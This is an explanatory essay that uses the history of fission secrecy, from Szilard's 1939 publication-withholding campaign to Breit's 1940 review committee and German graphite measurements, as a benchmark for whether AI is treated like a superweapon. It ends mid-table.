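# Fission secrecy and the Manhattan Project as a test of whether governments and laboratories treat AI as a superweapon

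## What is the fission benchmark, and what is it meant to measure?

The fission benchmark is the record of how physicists, and then the United States government, changed the way they worked after the discovery of nuclear fission. Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which releases some of its energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might lead to a bomb of enormous power. Over the next seven years, physicists kept papers out of the journals, and the government took over the research and divided it so that few people saw the whole. The government also built a huge industry without telling the public, and in 1946 it enacted a law that made nuclear information secret.

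The fission benchmark is a standard for judging whether anyone treats AI the way people would treat a technology they believed would become a superweapon. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the leading AI companies believe they are building "the most powerful weapon America has ever built", yet measure their security against that of "random tech startups". His complaint concerns only security. The history of fission allows a wider test, because the people involved changed what they published, whom they told, what the law allowed and what the country paid for.

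### Superweapons, general-purpose technologies and revealed belief

A superweapon is a technology that would give whoever holds it first a decisive military advantage, such as the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. People who call AI a superweapon mostly mean a future system, superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that such a system would design new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that analysts also worry AI might find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers,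 or build an impenetrable missile defence. The same paper reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, and that others expect spies to wipe out any lead.

A general-purpose technology has its effects over years, through wide use across the economy. Electricity is the standard example, and *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses it to argue that such technologies may matter more to military power than narrow inventions like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. The published version traces how electricity reached armed forces through communications, fortifications, transport and weapon control, and also raised the output of arms factories. This took many decades, and the first country to have electricity was never able to dictate terms to the rest. OpenAI takes a similar view of history in *International Security*,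 a paper on frontier AI.

AI could turn out to be both a superweapon and a general-purpose technology like electricity, and much depends on speed. Aschenbrenner has argued that if AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would give rivals time to catch up. A government or laboratory that expects a superweapon has reason to hide how it works, while one that expects something like electricity has reason to publish, sell and distribute it as widely as possible. Either expectation could justify heavy spending, so spending alone is weak evidence of which expectation is behind it.

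Revealed belief is what an actor's willingness to make sacrifices suggests it believes, as distinct from what it says. For example, President Franklin Roosevelt backed fission research after he was warned about uranium bombs in 1939. But for about three years the work sat with a badly run and poorly funded committee, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report without showing it to the scientists. The United States government spent about $15 million in those three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. This jump in spending is better evidence of when the government began to take the bomb seriously than anything officials said in 1939. Conduct is still an imperfect guide to belief, because an actor may lack the means to act on what it thinks or may have other reasons to be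 open about its work.

### How officials already use the comparison

AI is often compared with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, counts at least fifty rival analogies for AI and judges that the nuclear one has won. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, has become a favourite reference in Washington.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made such a project its top recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The Commission asked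 for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the Defense Department's highest priority for moving some orders ahead of others. The wartime project had a similar power to put its orders first. Neither request concerned secrecy. Two months later *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper opposing a race to superintelligence, noted that the proposal had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy.

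Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the phrase at a news conference on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium and which in 1944 was a closed town with guards at the gates. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," Wright said, and the radio station WPLN titled its report *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. Scientists from nine national laboratories spent that day trying out leading AI models in an event with OpenAI and Anthropic, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman attended, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

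President Donald Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order sets up a computing platform under the Department of Energy. The department is to train scientific AI models on federal data and apply them to problems in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, with universities and companies taking part. Existing classification rules still apply, but the Energy Secretary's yearly report on the mission must cover publications among its results. Much of the work depends on the money Congress has made available.

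Benson Pham, who wants a much larger national effort, describes the Genesis Mission in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* as a scientific platform for government laboratories that cannot organise private industry on the scale AGI would need. The mission's first year fits that description. The Department of Energy publicly put the total at 297 projects in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026, the mission's chief, Darío Gil, was disputing reports that his office had diverted research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A dispute over moving existing research money suggests a programme much smaller than the Manhattan Project.

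"Manhattan Project" in current use mostly means urgency and scale. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) propose three defining features: the government starts the project, it pools private computing resources, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They don't specify a level of secrecy, but for the physicists of 1939 secrecy came years before the large budgets.

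The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison altogether in his Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI Race Is Not Today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026). He argues that the analogy makes the present look better than it is. AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. That is a good reason not to expect AI to follow the bomb's path, but a weaker reason not to use the bomb as a benchmark, since a company that thought it was building a superweapon would also have to decide what to publish and whom to let in.

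### The physics, briefly

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if it is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Ord puts the growth needed for a useful release of energy at more than 20 orders of magnitude, which takes 67 rounds if *k* = 2. Whether uranium released enough neutrons for this was therefore a very sensitive question in early 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, was already urging colleagues to keep quiet about the subject.

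Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element that differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. A bomb cannot rely on slow neutrons, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. It needs fast neutrons and a concentrated mass of material that splits easily.

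The United States pursued two ways to get that material. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is extremely laborious because no chemical process can distinguish them. This separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The other was to make plutonium, a heavier element that Glenn Seaborg's team first isolated in early 1941. A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract much more cheaply.

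The main dates are these:

- December 1938: Hahn discovers fission in uranium.
- March and April 1939: Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes evidence that a chain reaction is possible.
- August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard helped to write, warning of a uranium bomb.
- September 1942: General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project.
- July and August 1945: the United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
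- August 1946: President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a legal category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data.

### What there is to guard in AI

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Physically, a trained model is a set of weights, a very large file of numbers that is sufficient to run the model on suitable computers. The blog essay *Classified Frontier* (2026) puts the cost of producing this file at billions of dollars of computing, on hundreds of thousands of chips running for months. Once produced, the file is easy to copy. The essay mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, printed the weights of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, as a book.

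Many laboratories keep their model weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, alter and run, and cannot withdraw them.

Laboratories also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training models. These resemble the fission papers of 1939 and 1940. A rival who learns them saves time and money but still has to assemble the chips, electricity and engineers, just as a government that had read every paper on uranium still had to build the factories. Model weights have no real counterpart in the 1940s. The nearest would be plutonium that a spy could copy. Anyone who regards AI as a superweapon therefore has a reason for secrecy that the physicists never had, because stealing the weights once could spare a rival most of the industrial effort.

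### The four indicators

Four kinds of conduct make the comparison with AI possible.

| Indicator | Conduct toward fission | What would match it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld findings | Physicists chose not to publish results, with no legal order | Laboratories and researchers hold back findings that would help others build dangerous systems |
| Compartmentalization | Project staff learned only what their jobs required | Laboratory staff see only the methods, code and weights that they need |
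| Secrecy by law and state control | Congress made nuclear information secret, and the government directed the work | A statute restricts technical information about AI, and the government directs frontier development |
| Share of national resources | The government put a measurable part of national output into one weapon | AI takes a comparable part, with the state deciding its purpose |

The rows test different people. A scientist or a company can withhold a paper at any time, but only a government can classify one. A laboratory might pass on the first two rows while the US government fails on the third, which would suggest that they differ in belief, or at least in urgency.

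Ord gives good reasons for using fission as the reference case. The people involved knew from the start how much was at stake, historians have studied the episode closely, and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb, so we can compare how different governments handled the same problem. Ord also warns against assuming that AI development will follow the same course, because there is no total war now and companies may do much of the work.

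The benchmark is also demanding. As *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out, governments directly oversee an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons, even compared with other weapons. Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with secrecy only in the last few steps of production. Even a partial match on state control would therefore set AI apart from most military technology.

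## How did physicists come to withhold their fission papers in 1939 and 1940?

Physicists in the United States tried twice to keep fission research out of print. In the spring of 1939, a few European refugees led by Leo Szilard asked laboratories in several countries to hold back their results, but the effort collapsed within a month. In the summer of 1940, the editors of American scientific journals agreed to let a committee of scientists screen fission papers before printing them, and this second attempt worked. No law or government order required either attempt. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs both from private papers and interviews.

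Scientists had always kept some secrets. A physicist with a promising result might say nothing until it was ready to print, so that nobody could use a hint to reach the next result first. This withholding for priority, the credit for being first, ends when the author publishes. Szilard wanted withholding for danger, in which the author gives up publication, perhaps indefinitely, so that a hostile government cannot use the result. The two motives conflict, because a physicist who stays silent about a danger may lose the credit to one who doesn't.

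### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard had worried about this for years before anyone knew of fission. In June 1934 he applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction and asked the authorities to keep it secret. British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown to keep them secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the patent was not published until September 1949.

Weart thinks Szilard used a patent because it was the only means then open to a scientist who wanted some control over the use of his work. But Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He wanted British officials to examine the idea closely, and he hoped they would pay for research. Szilard warned them of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In September 1935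 he explained his ideas in person at a military research department in Woolwich, and the War Office (1935) replied that it saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, kept the patent secret instead.

The War Office had reason to be unimpressed. Szilard's chain reaction needed a nuclear process that absorbs one neutron and releases more than one, and nobody had observed such a process. Some of the reactions he proposed would have released no energy. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work.

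In 1935 Szilard also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, with his first plan for keeping results secret. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share results in the "dangerous zone" only with each other. He expected people to find action "premature" until it was too late. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money. They also saw secrecy as alien to science, since even those who felt most responsible for how their work was used believed that research goes wrong without open criticism.

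Three years later, on 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Within weeks he learned of Otto Hahn's discovery of fission, and on 26 January 1939 he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal.

### New York and Paris, early 1939

By then Szilard was in New York. The leading nuclear physicist there was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to bombs and that they should keep it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

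Szilard remembered that conversation as the start of a lasting disagreement. Both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down something that probably wouldn't happen, and to Szilard meant assuming it would and taking precautions. They largely agreed on the physics. Fermi saw the same possibility, and by one account had roughly worked out the size of the hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. But he didn't think a one-in-ten chance was enough reason to give up publication.

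Szilard then turned to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whom colleagues called Joliot. Joliot (1937) had once offered him the use of a new high-voltage tube. Szilard now had a further reason to write. A secretary at Columbia had mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team, and Szilard had learned from it that Joliot's experiments were secret. He concluded that the French were working on fission and keeping quiet to protect their lead, a traditional reason for scientific secrecy. However, Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

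On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals, and might ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not reached a conclusion, but Szilard promised to cable if they did. He called the letter "merely a precaution".

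Szilard's letter to Joliot made little impression. Two days later Fermi also wrote to him. Fermi mentioned that he was working on fission, as he thought every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he said nothing about secrecy. So the French team had a personal letter from Szilard, who had no university post, followed by evidence that Fermi, a Nobel laureate, was competing with them. No cable arrived, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. "We simply published," recalled Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team.

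Meanwhile two groups at Columbia were reaching the same result. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard had a three-month guest appointment there and borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium for his experiment. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons from fission. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, found them by a different method. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look only just possible.

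They were finishing their papers on 15 March when German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. The next day they sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days after that, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi in Washington and pressed for secrecy. The idea repelled Fermi, who thought publication was basic to scientific morality. But he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

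Almost at once they learned of the French publication. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which everything depended. He also thought the Americans could eventually force Joliot to cooperate by continuing to withhold their results, because they would know what Joliot knew while he would not know what they knew. Szilard was right about who would know more, but he did not account for the fact that Joliot could keep publishing and receive all the credit. Fermi was not persuaded, and the two agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

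### How the 1939 scheme was supposed to work

While Pegram thought about it, Szilard and his friends went ahead. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who was a close friend of Halban, cabled Paris. He also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and the Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. The plan they put forward worked like this:

1. Authors send their papers to journals as usual, and the date of receipt certifies who had the result first.
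2. Editors delay printing until it is certain that publication would do no harm.
3. In the meantime, authors send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, so that research can continue.
4. Physicists who have not yet made a name receive extra salary from a special fund. Szilard added this later, when he took the plan to the government's uranium committee.

Only the second step keeps anything secret. The others limit the harm to physicists who withhold their papers. The date stamp protects their credit for discovering something first, and circulating manuscripts preserves some of the criticism that the British physicists had feared losing. The extra salary addresses an objection Szilard had probably heard from younger men at Columbia, who might lose their careers if a paper went unpublished.

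Under the plan, nobody had said who would decide that a paper had become harmless, and a laboratory that published anyway would face no penalty. Wigner warned Dirac that American scientists were willing to cooperate but knew they might lose out if others kept publishing. Weisskopf remembered thinking the effort was hopeless but worth trying, because "we were very much afraid of the Nazis".

The plan came close to working. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another prominent British physicist, promptly agreed to support it, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In Washington, Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, which mattered because his journal handled nearly every important American physics paper.

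Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist visiting the United States, went along despite his doubts. He thought it very unlikely that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he did not believe that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts when the subject was already public. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything on fission, though he apparently did not send it right away.

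### Why Joliot's team refused

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that an American news agency, Science Service, had told the press in February about work by Richard Roberts in Tuve's group. Szilard answered the next day that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons. The radioactive fragments emit these some seconds after fission, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. He asked again whether the French would hold back their papers. Joliot studied the question and cabled that he thought they should "publish now".

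Joliot gave only two reasons in a letter on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's concern, but that other people were working on the problem too, and that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what energy fission might release. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of the research. Taken literally, that condition would have included the German laboratories, which Szilard wanted to keep the results from.

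Joliot's colleagues later remembered more reasons than he had given. Weart lists several:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
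- If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
- Copies passing among laboratories in four countries would probably leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway.

Priority is more prominent in this list than in Joliot's letter. In March, Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's work. The team very probably saw this and would have learned from it that they had just lost credit to people who talked to the press. The later recollections are more convincing than the letter on this point, because Joliot was explaining himself to a colleague and had good reason to leave out money and credit.

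The French also thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing many tons. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery of fission during 1939, found that most nuclear physicists considered fission's use too distant to examine carefully. They assumed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

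Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless. He did not know how many laboratories had already agreed, and Szilard believed that a misunderstanding had settled the matter. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news was out. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and sworn him to secrecy. Szilard's correspondence with Tate and Mitchell (1940), the journal's editor and its publications manager, shows that the campaign achieved little at Columbia. On 28 March, before Weisskopf had sent his first telegram, Mitchell told Szilard that his paper would move from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue. It appeared in that issue, so the later telegrams did not delay it further.

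On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them wrote to their governments.

The official American history, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives a slightly different account. Smyth attributed Joliot's refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He also counted Fermi among the foreign-born physicists behind the early efforts at restriction. Fermi honoured the majority's decision in March, but Szilard's recollections and Weart's research both show him arguing against secrecy at every stage.

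### The uranium committee leaves it to the scientists

Szilard took the defeat calmly. In July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop certain types of publication later, as "a second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, physicists kept publishing almost as before. In January 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, published a review of the field that cited nearly a hundred papers from a single year.

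Szilard hoped that the uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, which Roosevelt had set up that autumn, would do something about secrecy, but it did very little. At a meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists organize whatever censorship they thought necessary among themselves. Yet Briggs had proposed, as Szilard recalled, to leave Szilard and Fermi out of that meeting because the subject was secret, although the research was theirs. Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, objected, and both men attended.

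By then Szilard had begun to censor himself. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon, in which he concluded that the reactor would very probably work. He asked the journal not to print it until he approved, and Mitchell agreed to keep the manuscript in her office. In April Tate accepted the paper and asked Szilard to shorten the introduction, but the journal continued to withhold it, much as the 1939 scheme had intended.

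Szilard was concerned about the danger, but he was also using the threat of publication to get the government's attention. He was frustrated that it had done almost nothing for months, and he told Einstein that he would publish the paper unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein passed this on to Sachs, who wrote to Roosevelt, and the President called for another meeting of the committee. When Szilard sent Tate the full paper, he wrote that an official request for delay was possible but not very likely.

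On 23 May Szilard told Tate that Briggs, as chairman of the committee, had now asked him to delay both the paper and a shorter version, which he had sent to the journal about a week before the full paper. Weart's judgement that the government itself would do nothing fairly describes its general policy, but Briggs did make this one request. It had no legal force, and Szilard had already been holding the paper back for three months.

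He also protected his claim to priority. Shortly after sending the paper, he found an error and rewrote a page, and he mailed himself a photocopy so that the postmark, 21 February 1940, would prove the date of the correction. In 1946, when he asked the journal to print the paper, he sent Tate that page as evidence.

### The spring of 1940

Anderson's doctoral thesis, on how uranium absorbs neutrons, was already in proof when Szilard persuaded him in late April to hold it back. Szilard had proposed a special fund for young physicists like Anderson, but it had not been set up.

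In the next, harder case, Anderson and Fermi had been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon seemed the only practical moderator for a reactor, provided it absorbed almost no neutrons, and they found that it absorbed extremely few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and "Fermi really lost his temper". But Pegram, who had ruled for publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year and got the wrong value.

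At the end of May, Turner sent Szilard a short paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". He had worked out that uranium-238 would turn into a new element in a reactor, and he predicted that this element, later named plutonium, would undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He thought his idea too wildly speculative to do any harm, but he wanted someone else to judge. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

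On 15 June the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and observed neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium in Turner's sequence. Their letter made public the first and most essential step of the process that Turner had just agreed to keep quiet. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had seen no connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

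McMillan and Abelson's letter showed the weakness of relying on each author's own judgement. Szilard could withhold a paper because he understood its implications, and Turner at least thought to ask about his, but McMillan and Abelson didn't know theirs was dangerous. Catching such papers required someone who knew the whole field to read them before publication.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun to arrange this. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner, whom he had known for years, had convinced him that there was a problem. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and at one of its meetings he argued for censorship. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. Some members were sceptical, but the Council set up a committee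 on publications, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals without waiting for further authority. He asked them to send him any fission paper they had doubts about, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the main committee. Breit usually mailed the paper to the other subcommittee members, who included Wigner, Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee approved some papers as innocuous. It could still show a withheld paper to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

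This system resembled what Szilard had suggested in 1939. Authors still had a dated record of priority, and trusted colleagues could still read their work. It improved on his ideas because a named group now decided what was dangerous, and because it depended on a handful of American editors instead of every laboratory in four countries. A physicist who disagreed had few other places to publish.

Editors and authors were free to ignore all this. Smyth called the arrangement "a purely voluntary one" and congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. Weart writes that physicists ran it with no government participation, which is slightly too strong, because Briggs, a member of the uranium subcommittee, directed the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. But neither he nor any other member could give an editor orders. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled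 what American journals published on fission. The main committee covered every field of possible military interest, and the arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had few papers to submit.

### What changed between 1939 and 1940

Most of the physicists who accepted censorship in 1940 had rejected or ignored it a year before. They accepted it partly because they had already argued about it. Wellerstein told Grace that the 1939 campaign, although it failed, got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and led to their first serious system for reviewing publications on security grounds.

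American physicists also had less to lose by withholding their papers. In 1939 they risked losing the credit to physicists in Paris, but by the summer of 1940 the British and French had been withholding their own fission work for months. The request also came from a committee of the National Research Council, which was harder to dismiss than a cable from two refugees.

New results probably influenced the few people who knew about them. The carbon measurement made a reactor much more likely, and Turner had shown what a reactor might produce. But most of the editors and scientists who agreed to Breit's plan had not seen this work, because the plan was meant to keep it from circulating.

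The war mattered more to them. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley where McMillan and Abelson had worked, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure "as recently as six months ago", but now supported it because "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what was left of the French army, and the United States would not enter the war for another year and a half.

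## Did withholding the papers work?

Withholding fission papers probably kept less from Germany and the Soviet Union than Szilard hoped. A French paper he had tried to stop was published anyway and helped start several government programmes, although most would probably have started soon without it. German wartime documents make it unlikely that knowing the carbon measurement Fermi withheld would have enabled Germany to build a working reactor, though historians have often suggested it might have.

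### The French paper of April 1939

On 22 April 1939 the French team published a paper estimating that each fission released three to four neutrons, and Weart traces several official programmes to it. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote separately to the War Office. Weart adds that the paper may also have provoked the letters on uranium that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists sent to their Academy of Sciences at about this time.

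The dates leave some doubt about whether the French estimate prompted the German letters. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactor experiments, Joos wrote because he had attended a talk on fission that his colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave at Göttingen that April. His letter led to a conference in Berlin on 29 April, which recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. If the French estimate set this off, the talk, the letter and the conference all took place within a week. Harteck and Groth wrote on 24 April, two days after the paper appeared. They may have reacted very quickly or already been planning to write.

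They had plenty of other reasons to write. The French had announced in March that fission releases neutrons, and the Columbia papers had appeared a week before the French estimate. Badash and colleagues found that the prospect of an enormously destructive bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939. Fermi had explained the possibility to American naval officers on 17 March, and the navy gave Columbia $1,500 for his research.

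The French estimate still mattered, because a chain reaction looks much more likely with three or four neutrons per fission than with two. Its publication probably led officials to take an interest sooner, perhaps by weeks or months. If the French had withheld it, officials would probably have become interested before long anyway.

Open publication had a more clearly documented effect in the Soviet Union. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the military use of atomic energy. He based his case on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad", as well as on Soviet work.

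### Why a reactor needs carbon that absorbs few neutrons

A neutron must hit many carbon atoms to slow down, and any of them may capture it instead. A natural-uranium reactor has very few neutrons to spare, so even a little capture can stop the chain reaction.

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will scatter or capture a neutron as a cross section, the target area that the nucleus effectively presents to the neutron. Cross sections are measured in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, assumed that carbon had a cross section of 4 barns for scattering a slow neutron and 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn) for capturing it. On those figures a neutron would bounce about 1,300 times for every capture. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor would stop multiplying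 neutrons if the capture cross section reached 7.8 millibarns.

Impurities make this worse, and boron is the most harmful. It captures slow neutrons about 250,000 times as readily as carbon does, so four boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the neutron losses.

Weart argues that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs in 1940. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

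### What Bothe's group measured

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen carried out the German experiment in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere of graphite, a dense form of carbon, 110 centimetres across, and lowered it into a tank of water with a neutron source at its centre. Small detectors inside the sphere recorded how the number of slow neutrons changed with distance. From this they worked out the diffusion length *L*, which is roughly how far slow neutrons spread before something captures them. The capture cross section then follows from

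σ(capture) = 1 / (3 × *N*² × σ(scattering) × *L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre. Heisenberg's figures implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres, but Bothe and Jensen measured 36. Because the length is squared, this meant that their graphite absorbed nearly three times as much as expected, about 9.2 millibarns per atom.

Bothe and Jensen next tested whether the carbon or its impurities were responsible for the result. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a disk. If impurities were responsible, the disk should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons that reached it, but it absorbed 7%. They therefore blamed the carbon, put carbon's own absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, and concluded that it could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

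*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found two problems. Bothe, like Fermi, had used a scattering figure that was too low. More importantly, boron had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so the ash looked much cleaner than the graphite had been. Researchers did not fully understand this process until the 1950s.

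Fermi had the same problem that month. He burned a sample of American graphite and found less than half the absorption its measured boron content implied. Szilard suggested that the boron had evaporated, but a physicist at the company that had analysed the graphite thought this unlikely. In April 1941 Hanle made the same suggestion about Bothe's graphite, and by March 1942 he had measured about seven boron atoms per million in it.

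| Estimate of capture by pure carbon | Date | Millibarns |
|---|---|---|
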